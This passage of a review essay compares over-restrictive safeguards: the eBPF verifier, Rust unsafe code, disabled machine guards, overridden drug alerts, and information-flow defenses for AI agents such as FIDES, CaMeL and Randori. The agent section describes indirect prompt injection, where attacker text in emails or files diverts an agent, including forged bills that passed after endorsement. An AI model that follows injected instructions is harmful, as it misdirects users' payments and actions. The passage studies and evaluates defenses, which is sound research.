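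Rex relies on the Rust compiler for most of its safety and checks the rest while the program runs. For example, a timer stops a program that runs for too long, so nobody has to prove in advance that it will finish. This approach removes the limit on program size, but the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler and Rex's run-time code being correct.

False rejections can also disrupt systems already in use. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an incident in which the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs after a server restarted, cutting off the network for an entire cluster of machines.

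### How often the verifier is wrong

Jia and colleagues looked only for false rejections, so their study cannot show what share of all rejections are false. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), Zheng, Ji and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections from a programming forum, GitHub projects and the kernel's own tests. They attribute 191 (81%) to bugs in the program. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the fix was in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

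The true share of false rejections is probably higher than 19%. Zheng and colleagues classified each case by where the developer fixed it, and treated any change to the program's source as a bug fix. But developers also change the source when they rewrite a safe program to satisfy the verifier, so this method could count many of the workarounds in Jia and colleagues' study as bug fixes. The kernel's tests also include programs with deliberate errors, which would raise the share of real bugs.

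Developers often can't tell from the verifier's error message whether a rejection is correct. Almost half of the rejections returned only a general code for an invalid argument, and one message had nine different causes. Zheng and colleagues built bpfix, a tool that shows where the verifier lost the information it needed. They tested it by asking language models to repair 75 rejected programs. Qwen3.6 27B, a mid-sized model, repaired 22 on its first attempt with the verifier's own log and 38 with bpfix's explanation. Poor explanations therefore cause some of the difficulty of repairing rejected programs, and developers can improve the explanations without relaxing the check.

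### A more precise verifier and its risks

Kernel developers have raised the verifier's limits since BMC was split into smaller programs, and they continue to make its analysis more precise. Tracking relations between registers is the obvious remedy for the buffer example, but Cai and colleagues note that it would make the verifier slower and more complex. A bug in the added code could let an unsafe program into the kernel.

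Narrower improvements are easier to justify. Vishwanathan and colleagues worked on a fault that arises on paths the program can never take. For example, a register's known bits may show that it equals 15 while its range is still 0 to 15. If the program tested whether the register was at most 10, an older version of the verifier used only the range, so it followed the impossible path and derived a range with a lower limit of 15 and an upper limit of 10. It then discarded its limits for that register and could reject the program because of code that never runs. Kernel developers spent more than three years patching variants of this fault.

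The new method detects such contradictions immediately. It tests whether the lowest value in the range fits the bit pattern and, if not, jumps to the next value that does. The pattern x100, for example, allows only 4 and 12. If the range is 5 to 11, 5 does not fit, and the next value that does is 12, which is too large. No value is possible, so the verifier can skip the path. The complete check adds 1.48% to the verifier's work on average. Vishwanathan and colleagues proved that the jump operation is correct, and Linux now includes it.

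A more ambitious plan moves the difficult reasoning out of the kernel. In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a proposal to the kernel's mailing list, Sun (2025) suggested using a solver outside the kernel when the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe. The solver searches for a proof, and the kernel only has to check it. For the buffer example, the proof takes 33 steps, including one that derives n + (800 − n) = 800. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but Sun's proposal adds a checker of only about 5,000 lines to the kernel. With this method, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed.

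Starovoitov (2025), a kernel maintainer, replied that many of the failures in Sun's wider collection of about 1,500 program files were similar, and asked which gaps remained beyond three known patterns. If a few patterns account for most false rejections, targeted fixes might be enough.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the small proof checker that Sun proposed, some of which could make it accept an invalid proof and admit an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in the Lean proof assistant that it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. In tests on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every one that Sun's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that Sun's checker rejected, and it was 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel. Keel's guarantee still depends on the verifier requesting a proof of the correct condition.

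A safeguard that rejects too much safe code can therefore become weaker even if nobody switches it off, because developers demand a more precise check and the code that provides it may be unsound. The bugs in the proof checker are evidence of this risk, and Keel shows that careful verification can reduce it.

### Rust's "unsafe" blocks

The Rust compiler prevents common memory errors, such as using memory that the program has already released. Every piece of memory has one owner, and other parts of the program can borrow it through references. At any time, a piece of memory can have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it.

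These rules exclude some safe programs. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function that splits a list in two and returns two references, one for changing each half. The halves do not overlap, so the function is safe. But the compiler does not distinguish between the elements of a list, so it finds two references that can change the same list and rejects the function. The rules also exclude a direct implementation of a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both of its neighbours.

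Programmers can get past such restrictions by marking a block of code "unsafe". Inside the block they can do a few things that the compiler normally forbids, such as calling functions marked unsafe and using raw pointers, which the borrowing rules do not cover. The compiler's other checks still apply. Rust's standard library has a function that uses an unsafe block to split a list, and other programmers can call it without writing unsafe code themselves. By convention, whoever writes an unsafe block should ensure that no safe code can misuse it.

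Rust programmers share code in packages called crates. Astrauskas and colleagues found unsafe code in 23.6% of 31,867 crates from January 2020. An earlier study, which used different methods, found it in 29% of crates from September 2018. According to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, 19.11% of about 127,000 crates used the `unsafe` keyword in May 2024, and 34.35% directly called another crate that did. The share of crates with unsafe code seems to be falling, but the number rose from 7,507 in the 2020 study to 24,362 in May 2024 because there are many more crates.

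Most unsafe blocks are short. In the 2020 study, three quarters contained at most 21 of the compiler's internal instructions, and even a block with two trivial function calls needs 12.

### How much unsafe code responds to strictness

Much unsafe code is unrelated to false rejections. The Rust Foundation reports that most uses of unsafe code are calls to code in other languages, such as C, which the Rust compiler cannot check. In data from Astrauskas and colleagues, 44.6% of unsafe function definitions were links to foreign code. The share depends on the measure. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) cites an analysis of the 2018 crates in which 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to foreign code.

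It is harder to measure how often programmers use unsafe code because the compiler is too strict. As a rough indicator, Astrauskas and colleagues counted unsafe blocks that force the compiler to treat a value as a different type, a technique Rust's documentation suggests for working around certain limitations. These made up 8.9% of all unsafe blocks. The figure may be too high, because programmers also convert types for other reasons, or too low, because it misses cases like the list-splitting function, which uses a raw pointer instead.

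Strictness also leads programmers to write some unsafe code for speed. Rust normally checks at run time that a position in a list exists, even when the programmer knows it does. Functions that skip such checks accounted for 5.9% of the unsafe calls in the 2020 study. We can't add this to the 8.9%, which is a share of blocks, but both figures suggest that strictness explains only a minority of unsafe code, perhaps around a tenth.

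The reasons programmers give for using unsafe code are consistent with this but do not settle the question. In *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation*, McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 Rust developers and then surveyed another 160, of whom 70% used unsafe code to call foreign functions. When asked why they used unsafe code, 77% said they knew of no safe alternative, 47% said it was faster or took less memory, and 18% said it was easier; they could give more than one reason. Having no safe alternative could mean that the programmer had to call C or that the compiler had rejected a safe design, and the survey does not distinguish between the two.

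The survey also suggests that programmers sometimes use unsafe code without establishing that they need it. Of those who used it for performance, only 46% measured the difference always or most of the time. Of those who said they had no alternative, 65% were always or mostly certain that a safe version was impossible.

### Marked exceptions compared with workarounds

Rust programmers can also work around the rules without writing "unsafe". For a doubly linked list, they can store the items in an array and have each item record its neighbours' positions in it. The compiler accepts this but no longer checks that each position refers to the right item. If a position is out of range, the program stops with an error. If the position now holds a different item, the program may continue with the wrong data. The program remains memory-safe but loses much of the protection that references provide.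 Counts of unsafe code don't include this workaround, so they understate how much programmers adapt to the compiler's strictness.

Rust programmers mark exceptions to the safety checks as unsafe, so reviewers at least know where to look. *MISRust* (2026) compares Rust with a set of safety guidelines for C++. Of the 69 guidelines that still matter in Rust, programmers can violate 36 only in unsafe code. The amount of unsafe code also need not increase as a project grows. *Tock* (2026) reports that the kernel of Tock, an operating system written in Rust, grew considerably over a decade while its amount of unsafe code stayed steady.

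But reviewing only the marked block may not be enough. Astrauskas and colleagues point out that an unsafe block can depend on a value that other functions can change, so an edit to safe code elsewhere can make the block dangerous. In the survey by McCormack and colleagues, 88% of respondents checked the unsafe code in the crates they relied on only sometimes or never.

Errors in unsafe code reach other programs: a programmer who writes only safe Rust can trigger a memory error through someone else's faulty unsafe block. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes a tool that scanned more than 100,000 crates. Its developers inspected about 10,000 of them by hand and confirmed 114 bugs in 83 crates. That is less than 1% of the crates inspected, but the true share may be higher because the tool and the inspectors may have missed some bugs. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026)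 reports confirmed bugs of this kind in other crates and in the Linux kernel's Rust code.

The workarounds in eBPF avoid this danger because the verifier checks the whole rewritten program, including any assembly code. But they take extra work, make code harder to maintain and sometimes require dropping a feature. Splitting a program into seven may also introduce ordinary mistakes, but Jia and colleagues did not measure this. A developer who gives up on eBPF can instead write a kernel module, which faces no such verification. None of these studies counts how many developers do so, and even a few could offset some of the safety gained from the verifier's strictness.

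No study compares the harm from unsafe blocks with the harm from workarounds on similar projects. On the available evidence, workarounds that a sound checker has to approve prevent memory errors better than unsafe blocks do, but they require more work from the programmer.

A project can also restrict who may write unsafe code. Rex forbids it in extensions and confines it to 360 lines in a shared library maintained by trusted developers. Tock's developers ban it from some of their crates. In the other crates, contributors kept finding new uses for unsafe code, often to support unusual hardware, and Tock's developers now think they should have provided more ready-made safe interfaces.

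## Machine guards and drug alerts: how often people defeat safeguards

Rust gives programmers an official way to bypass the compiler's rules. Factory workers often have no such option when a machine guard blocks a necessary task, and some disable the guard. Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions but usually lets them dismiss the warning. Researchers have studied machine guards and drug alerts for about two decades, so both provide better evidence than the Uber crash on whether over-restrictive safeguards lead people to defeat them.

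A machine guard usually enforces a strengthened specification. The original requirement is that no moving part injures anyone, but a machine can't easily detect that someone is about to get hurt. Designers therefore add an interlock, a device that lets the machine run only while the guard is closed. Whether the guard is closed is easy to check, but the interlock rules out some safe work, such as watching a slowly turning tool from a safe distance with the guard open.

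### Disabled guards on German metalworking machines

In the early 2000s, German accident investigators suspected that workers often disabled protective devices on purpose, but accident statistics did not record this. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues investigated the problem for HVBG, then the federation of accident insurers for German industry, in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006).

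A 2004 survey asked 940 people how common it was for workers to disable protective devices on machines. About 65% of respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people attending safety courses. Overall, respondents estimated that 37% of the devices had been permanently or temporarily disabled. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower figure, just under a third. Both figures are opinions rather than counts, because the questionnaire asked what percentage respondents believed to be disabled.

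The second part of the study covered 202 actual machines. Inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire when they found a disabled device on a routine visit, or when an employee told them about one. The machines were not especially old; 58% dated from 1995 or later.

Workers had disabled the devices mainly for automatic operation (normal production) and for setting up the machine. Apfeld and colleagues found that about 30 to 40% of the machines affected in these two modes offered no safe way to do the work with the device active. The 940 respondents in the general survey most often named clearing faults (45%) and setting up the machine (40%).

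Inspectors also asked the operators what they gained by working without the device. About a quarter said the work went faster or they produced more, and a similar share wanted a better view of the process. Another 9% said the work was impossible with the device in place. Nearly a third regarded the device as harassment and thought the machine did not need one. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger of working without the device 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it 4.2.

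When workers disabled a device for a particular task, it stayed disabled during automatic operation in 69% of cases. A guard that blocks one occasional task can therefore end up leaving workers unprotected during normal production too.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from false rejections and how much from inconvenience. The machines with no safe way to do the work are better evidence of over-restriction, but only if the task could be made safe, for example at a lower speed. All 202 machines in the study had a disabled device, so the results can't show whether workers leave less obstructive guards alone.

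### Rating the incentive to defeat a guard

The study led to a method for finding troublesome guards before anyone disables them. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes it. (DGUV is the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, and the title means "incentive to defeat protective devices on machines".)

The assessor takes one protective device at a time and lists every task it affects, from production to cleaning and repair. For each task, someone who knows the machine answers these questions:

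- Does the designer permit this task in the operating mode that the worker would use?
- Can the worker do the task without defeating the device?
- If the device were not there, what would the worker gain, such as speed or a better view, and would the gain be slight or clear?

The incentive to defeat the safeguard is high if the answer to either of the first two questions is no. If both answers are yes, an incentive is present if the worker would still gain something by defeating the safeguard, and the incentive is low if the worker would gain nothing.

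Suppose a milling machine has a door that doesn't affect production and slightly slows cleaning, but makes it impossible to align the tool. The incentive to disable the door is low for production, present for cleaning and high for alignment. The overall rating is high because the method uses the worst task instead of an average. That choice is based on the finding that workers often leave a device disabled after the task that gave them a reason to disable it.

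DGUV considers a machine with a high rating unsafe, even if all its guards work as designed. A middle rating means that the designer should look for improvements, but it doesn't predict whether workers will disable the device, since that also depends on the company's culture. DGUV is less cautious elsewhere in the document, where it presents the 37% estimate as proven and lists among the study's results that the probability of defeating an unsuitable device is directly proportional to the benefit. The data cannot establish such a relationship, because all the machines had disabled devices.

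The same idea has gradually entered ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards. In an amendment to the original standard, ISO (2007) noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat an interlock. The 2013 edition had a clause called ["Design to minimize defeat possibilities"], and DIN, the German standards body, lists one in the current edition called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat".

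*ISO 14119 (2013)*, a summary by the interlock maker Fortress Safety, explains the procedure in the 2013 edition of the standard. The designer first meets the basic requirements for interlocks. If nobody would then have a foreseeable reason to defeat the device, the designer need do nothing more. Otherwise, the designer must consider whether changing the machine could remove or reduce that reason. According to *MaSeM*, a page by DGUV's research institute IFA, the standard includes the institute's method for rating such incentives.

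A typical remedy is a set-up mode, which lets the machine move with the guard open, but only at a safely limited speed. In effect, the designer replaces the condition "the guard is closed" with "the guard is closed or the machine is moving slowly". The new condition permits more work and, if the speed limit is low enough, still implies the original requirement.

### Has the share of disabled guards fallen?

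DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In woodworking and metalworking companies, the estimate was 39.6%.

Neither figure can be compared directly with the 37% from 2006, which was a share of devices rather than machines. If every machine has three guards and workers have disabled at least one on 39.6% of the machines, the share of guards disabled could be anywhere from 13.2% (one on each of those machines) to 39.6% (all three). The new estimate for wood and metal is therefore compatible with either a large fall or no improvement. Among respondents, 57.3% thought disabling guards had become less common over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

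The reasons seem to have changed little. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%) as the tasks for which workers disable safeguards.

Reported defeating also varied by type of safeguard. 45.4% of respondents said that workers defeat movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers. A light barrier stops the machine when something enters the danger zone, a condition closer to the original requirement than whether a door is shut. The lower figure for these devices fits the idea that more accurate safeguards are bypassed less, and DGUV explains that people generally find them less of a hindrance. But they may also be harder to disable, and the category includes two-hand controls, which keep both of the operator's hands occupied.

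In companies whose managers at least sometimes tolerated disabling safeguards, respondents estimated that workers had done so on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in companies whose managers did not tolerate it. Tolerance may encourage workers to disable guards, or managers may tolerate it because the machines are unusable with the guards in place.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's record and warns of possible problems, such as an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. Continuing despite the warning is an override, which is closer to an escape hatch than to a bypass.

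*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates for drug alerts between 46.2% and 96.2%. In many of the studies, experts also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. They approved of 29.4% to 100% of overrides overall, and 0% to 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts.

Experts within each study usually agreed with one another, but different studies may use different standards. In a study of outpatients from 2009 to 2011 by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include in their review, doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts, and the experts judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years. The override rate was also 60%, but the experts judged 68.2%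 of the overrides they examined appropriate.

A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did, the alert served its purpose, but they may also have picked a convenient reason to dismiss it.

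Some overrides are harmful. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined adverse drug effects, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in those effects.

### Why alert lists are so broad

Whether two drugs will harm a patient depends on the doses, the timing, the patient's health and how closely staff monitor the treatment. Alert software often lacks some of this information, so it checks only whether both drugs appear in the patient's record within a certain period. This check resembles a conservative approximation because it treats every patient as if the unknown details were unfavourable. However, it is not sound, because the software can miss an interaction that is not on its list or a drug that nobody recorded.

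*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 "very severe" alerts its software issued between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. One cause of false alerts was missing patient data, such as the QTc value, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity used to judge the risk of a dangerous rhythm. Another was that the software checked past and present prescriptions over too long a period, so switching from one drug to another could trigger an alert even if the treatments never overlapped.

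One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the alerts. A few targeted fixes might therefore remove many false rejections, as with the eBPF verifier.

Liability is probably another reason suppliers keep the lists long. A supplier may be blamed if it leaves out an interaction and a patient is harmed, whereas an unnecessary alert has little consequence for the supplier. *Managing Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that fewer than 10% of the interactions that drug databases flag have observable effects, yet clinicians have to deal with every warning.

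### Do false alerts cause the overrides?

We can't answer this from high override rates alone, because doctors may be overriding only the false alerts. The study by Nanji and colleagues is a better test because it compares several types of alert in the same setting. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the experts considered inappropriate.

| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
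|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. Yet by the experts' criteria, they had good reason to override at least 71% of the allergy alerts and no good reason to override 69% of the kidney alerts. The accuracy of the alerts therefore does not explain how often doctors overrode each type.

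One possible explanation is alert fatigue, in which frequent unimportant alerts make people dismiss the important ones too. Another is inconvenience, since a doctor may have to work out a new dose to comply with a kidney alert but can often just cancel a duplicate drug. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested what happens when the software shows only the alerts that matter most in intensive care. Their trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new system one after another in random order, so that units that have switched can be compared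 with those still waiting.

*Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports a trial of 9,887 patients. The number of high-risk combinations given per 1,000 drug administrations fell by 12%, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Staff also monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations properly. Showing doctors fewer warnings therefore made their prescribing safer, as one would expect if unimportant alerts had been making them pay less attention to important ones.

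This is the strongest evidence here that over-restriction makes a safeguard less effective, but the effect was modest. Doctors still continued most high-risk drug combinations, although some may have been the best treatment available. The trial both reduced the number of alerts and raised their average relevance, so it can't show whether doctors had lost trust in the alerts or had too many to read.

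Other evidence suggests that trimming the list is not enough. The primary care alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already been screened to leave out unimportant warnings, and doctors still overrode 60% of them. Without figures from before the screening, we can't tell whether it helped. The experts examined 496 overrides and approved of most, so many unnecessary alerts evidently remained, but they judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. The overrides they examined came from the 62 doctors and other prescribers with the highest override rates, so they may not be typical.

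Making alerts stricter may sometimes work better than making them rarer. Poly and colleagues mention findings that "hard-stop" alerts, which block the prescription, might reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them carefully. But a false hard stop can delay treatment the patient needs.

Much of the wider research is too weak to settle these questions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 12 of its 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal influences, and only 2 of its 13 randomised trials concealed in advance which group each participant would join. It is also unclear how much worse off patients are when doctors ignore drug interaction alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight controlled studies in a search up to the end of 2024, and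 describes the effect of these alerts on patients as unproven.

For machine guards, the evidence is weaker still. IFA called the 2006 study the only systematic investigation, and neither that study nor the later survey changed a guard to see how workers would respond. A trial could add a safe set-up mode to some machines and compare how many guards workers disable on those and on unchanged machines. It would need to start with both intact and disabled guards, because workers who have disabled a guard may not restore it even after their reason for disabling it is gone.

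## AI agents: information-flow rules and permission prompts

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, edit files or send money. Some of its safeguards block an action outright, as a machine guard does. Others ask the user to decide, as a drug alert does.

Agents need safeguards partly because they read text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. One specification that would prevent this is "untrusted text must not influence consequential actions", such as payments and messages to other people.

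Nobody can check this specification exactly for a large language model. The model computes each word of its output from all the text in its input, and nothing in the computation records which passages affected the result. To prove that an email had no influence, a checker would have to show that the model would take the same action whatever the email said. The number of possible emails is practically unlimited, and the verifiers described earlier can prove anything useful only for far smaller networks.

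### How labels spread

Information-flow control checks whether untrusted text could have influenced an action, which is much easier than checking whether it did. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. Sensitive tools accept only trusted calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. FIDES gives a model's output the combined labels of everything in its input, because it cannot trace influence through the model more precisely.

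Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that a plumber has sent by email, and the agent uses the simplest form of labelling:

1. The request comes from the user, so it is trusted.
2. The agent opens the email. Anyone can send an email, so the text is untrusted.
3. The system adds the email to the conversation, and the whole conversation becomes untrusted.
4. The model reads the conversation and proposes to pay £240 into the plumber's account. The proposal inherits the untrusted label.
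5. The payment tool accepts only trusted calls, so the system blocks the payment.

The invoice is genuine and the user wants to pay it, but the email determined the account and the amount, which the specification itself forbids. Blocking the payment is therefore not a false rejection.

The approximation causes a further loss through false rejections. Suppose the user next types in a landlord's account number and asks the agent to pay the rent. The email has no bearing on the rent, but it is still in the conversation, so the system blocks this payment too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls the gradual spread of restrictive labels "label creep".

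*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured how often labelling raises false alarms. Of 140 test scenarios where untrusted content did not affect the later action, FIDES flagged 94 and NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, flagged one. In another group of 14 scenarios, NeuroTaint gave a false alarm in all 14 and FIDES in nine. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which untrusted content affected the agent's choices indirectly, so it was not sound for every kind of influence. NeuroTaint missed three of the 40. Costa and colleagues accept a similar limit in their guarantee for secret data, which covers direct flows but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. They argue that preventing such inferences would rule out too many actions.

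### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The rent payment fails because the model that plans the agent's actions has read the email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values to the program, but cannot use tools. An attacker's email can change the value of a variable or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add new steps.

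CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy checks these records before each tool call and either allows or denies it.

FIDES lets the model choose one step at a time, as usual, but hides untrusted results from it. The model receives only a variable name, which it can pass to a tool or to a quarantined model. It can open the variable to read the contents if necessary, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

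With either system, the rent payment can go ahead because the planning model never reads the email. The invoice is harder because the payment details are in the email. The planning model can have the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, then call the payment tool with those two variables. The decision to pay now comes from the user alone, but the account number and amount still come from the email.

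Whether the payment goes through depends on which labels the policy checks. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the policy checked only the label on the decision to pay, so FIDES could pay the genuine invoice but also a forged one. A policy that requires the account number to be trusted would block both.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, along with attacks meant to divert the agent. The table shows Costa and colleagues' figures for the share of ordinary tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed when not under attack. The last column is for the simplest labelling, in which everything the agent reads affects the label of the whole conversation. The averages weight each setting equally.

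| Setting | Unprotected | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on | Simple labelling, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 37.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 87.6% | 79.0% | 54.3% | 17.1% |
| Average | 84.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% | 44.4% |

FIDES therefore lowered the average by about 23 percentage points. The model lost roughly 6 points because it had to work with hidden values, and 17 because the policy blocked actions. GPT-4o, a weaker model, lost 34 points in total, about 24 from hidden values and 11 from the policy. A more capable model handles hidden values better, but it still cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

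Losses are largest in settings where the agent most often has to read untrusted data to decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of the tasks in each of the banking and Slack settings this way, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks. Many of the failed banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. FIDES should ideally be able to complete the tasks outside this category, which are about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. With o1, it was already close to both figures, so a better model would probably add little in those settings.

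Some failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent fetched the list of all channels. Because the list was untrusted, opening it restricted what the agent could do afterwards.

FIDES completed fewer tasks, but it stopped every attack that its policies were meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent using GPT-4o.

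### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL's policy checks can be even more restrictive. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without the checks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without them and 18 with them. CaMeL kept its two-model design in every run, so the difference reflects only the policy checks. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the identical results with the checks on suggest that the policy limited performance, rather than the model.

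The checks prevented few additional attacks in this benchmark, because separating planning from reading had already stopped almost all of them. Across the two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the checks, and none of 588 succeeded with them. The checks could still be useful against a real attacker, who can adapt to a defence in ways that a fixed set of test attacks cannot. But a user who worries mainly about ordinary attacks may reasonably doubt that stopping the last 1% is worth losing nearly half of the completed tasks.

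TypeGuard, a later system that uses Haskell's type checker, shows a similar loss. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks need information flows that no secure policy would allow.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, of all 97 tasks, CaMeL completed 29 and the paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while SecureClaw let a few through. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's published code, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

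Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. An agent protected on its own may still receive another agent's untrusted data as if it were a trusted instruction, so their system, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. No attacks succeeded in their tests, compared with 12.9% without protection. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion less for more capable models, and only modestly for the strongest. However, they ran these experiments without security policies, so the results leave out the part of CaMeL that accounted for the losses in the banking tests.

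Protection can also take more computing. In tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.) The FIDES version used so many tokens because it called the planning model with the full history at every step.

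### Declassification and endorsement

Designers can slow label creep without relaxing any label by dividing the work among several agents, so that sensitive data reaches only some of them. Gregory and colleagues tested this in a simulation without language models. Each task had 20 steps, some of which introduced sensitive data, and they measured the share of steps that ran under a restrictive label. Adding agents reduced that share, as did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents. Direct communication between agents also helped, since intermediaries pick up the labels of everything they pass on. But if every agent can contact every other, the number of connections to monitor grows from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20.

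Even the best arrangement left many steps under a restrictive label. The label would not block every one of these steps in practice, so the count is only a rough guide to lost work. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone is not enough and designers also need a way to remove labels.

Removing a secrecy label is called declassification, and treating untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. FIDES has a limited form of both. The planning model can send the quarantined model a query that has only a few permitted answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may then treat the answer as trusted, because a "yes" or "no" has little room for an attacker's instructions. But an attacker can still control which answer the agent receives. Ten yes-or-no queries allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so the guarantee weakens as the agent sends more of them.

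Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can endorse untrusted data, but only in a program it writes before it reads any. An attacker therefore cannot use that data to make Randori add an endorsement. The table shows how many of the 48 banking runs each agent completed with its checks on.

| Model | Randori with endorsement | Randori without endorsement | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | not reported | 18 |
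| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 30 | not reported |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 26 | 18 |

Endorsement recovered five or six runs per model. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is impossible without endorsement. Even without it, Randori completed more runs than CaMeL. Much of CaMeL's loss therefore seems to come from its particular policies and label tracking rather than from information-flow control in general. Garby and colleagues also give a machine-checked proof that Randori's labels track influence correctly wherever a program uses no endorsement, and CaMeL has no comparable proof.

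Two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Once the program had endorsed the file, the forged bill carried the same labels as a genuine one would have. Without endorsement, the system blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of the real bill.

The other common remedy is to ask the user. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents that asked simulated users to approve certain actions completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 requests per task. This appears to remove the loss entirely, but with real users the guarantee depends on how carefully they review each request.

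### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before changing files or running most commands. This rule was very conservative because it treated almost every command as possibly harmful, although most are routine.

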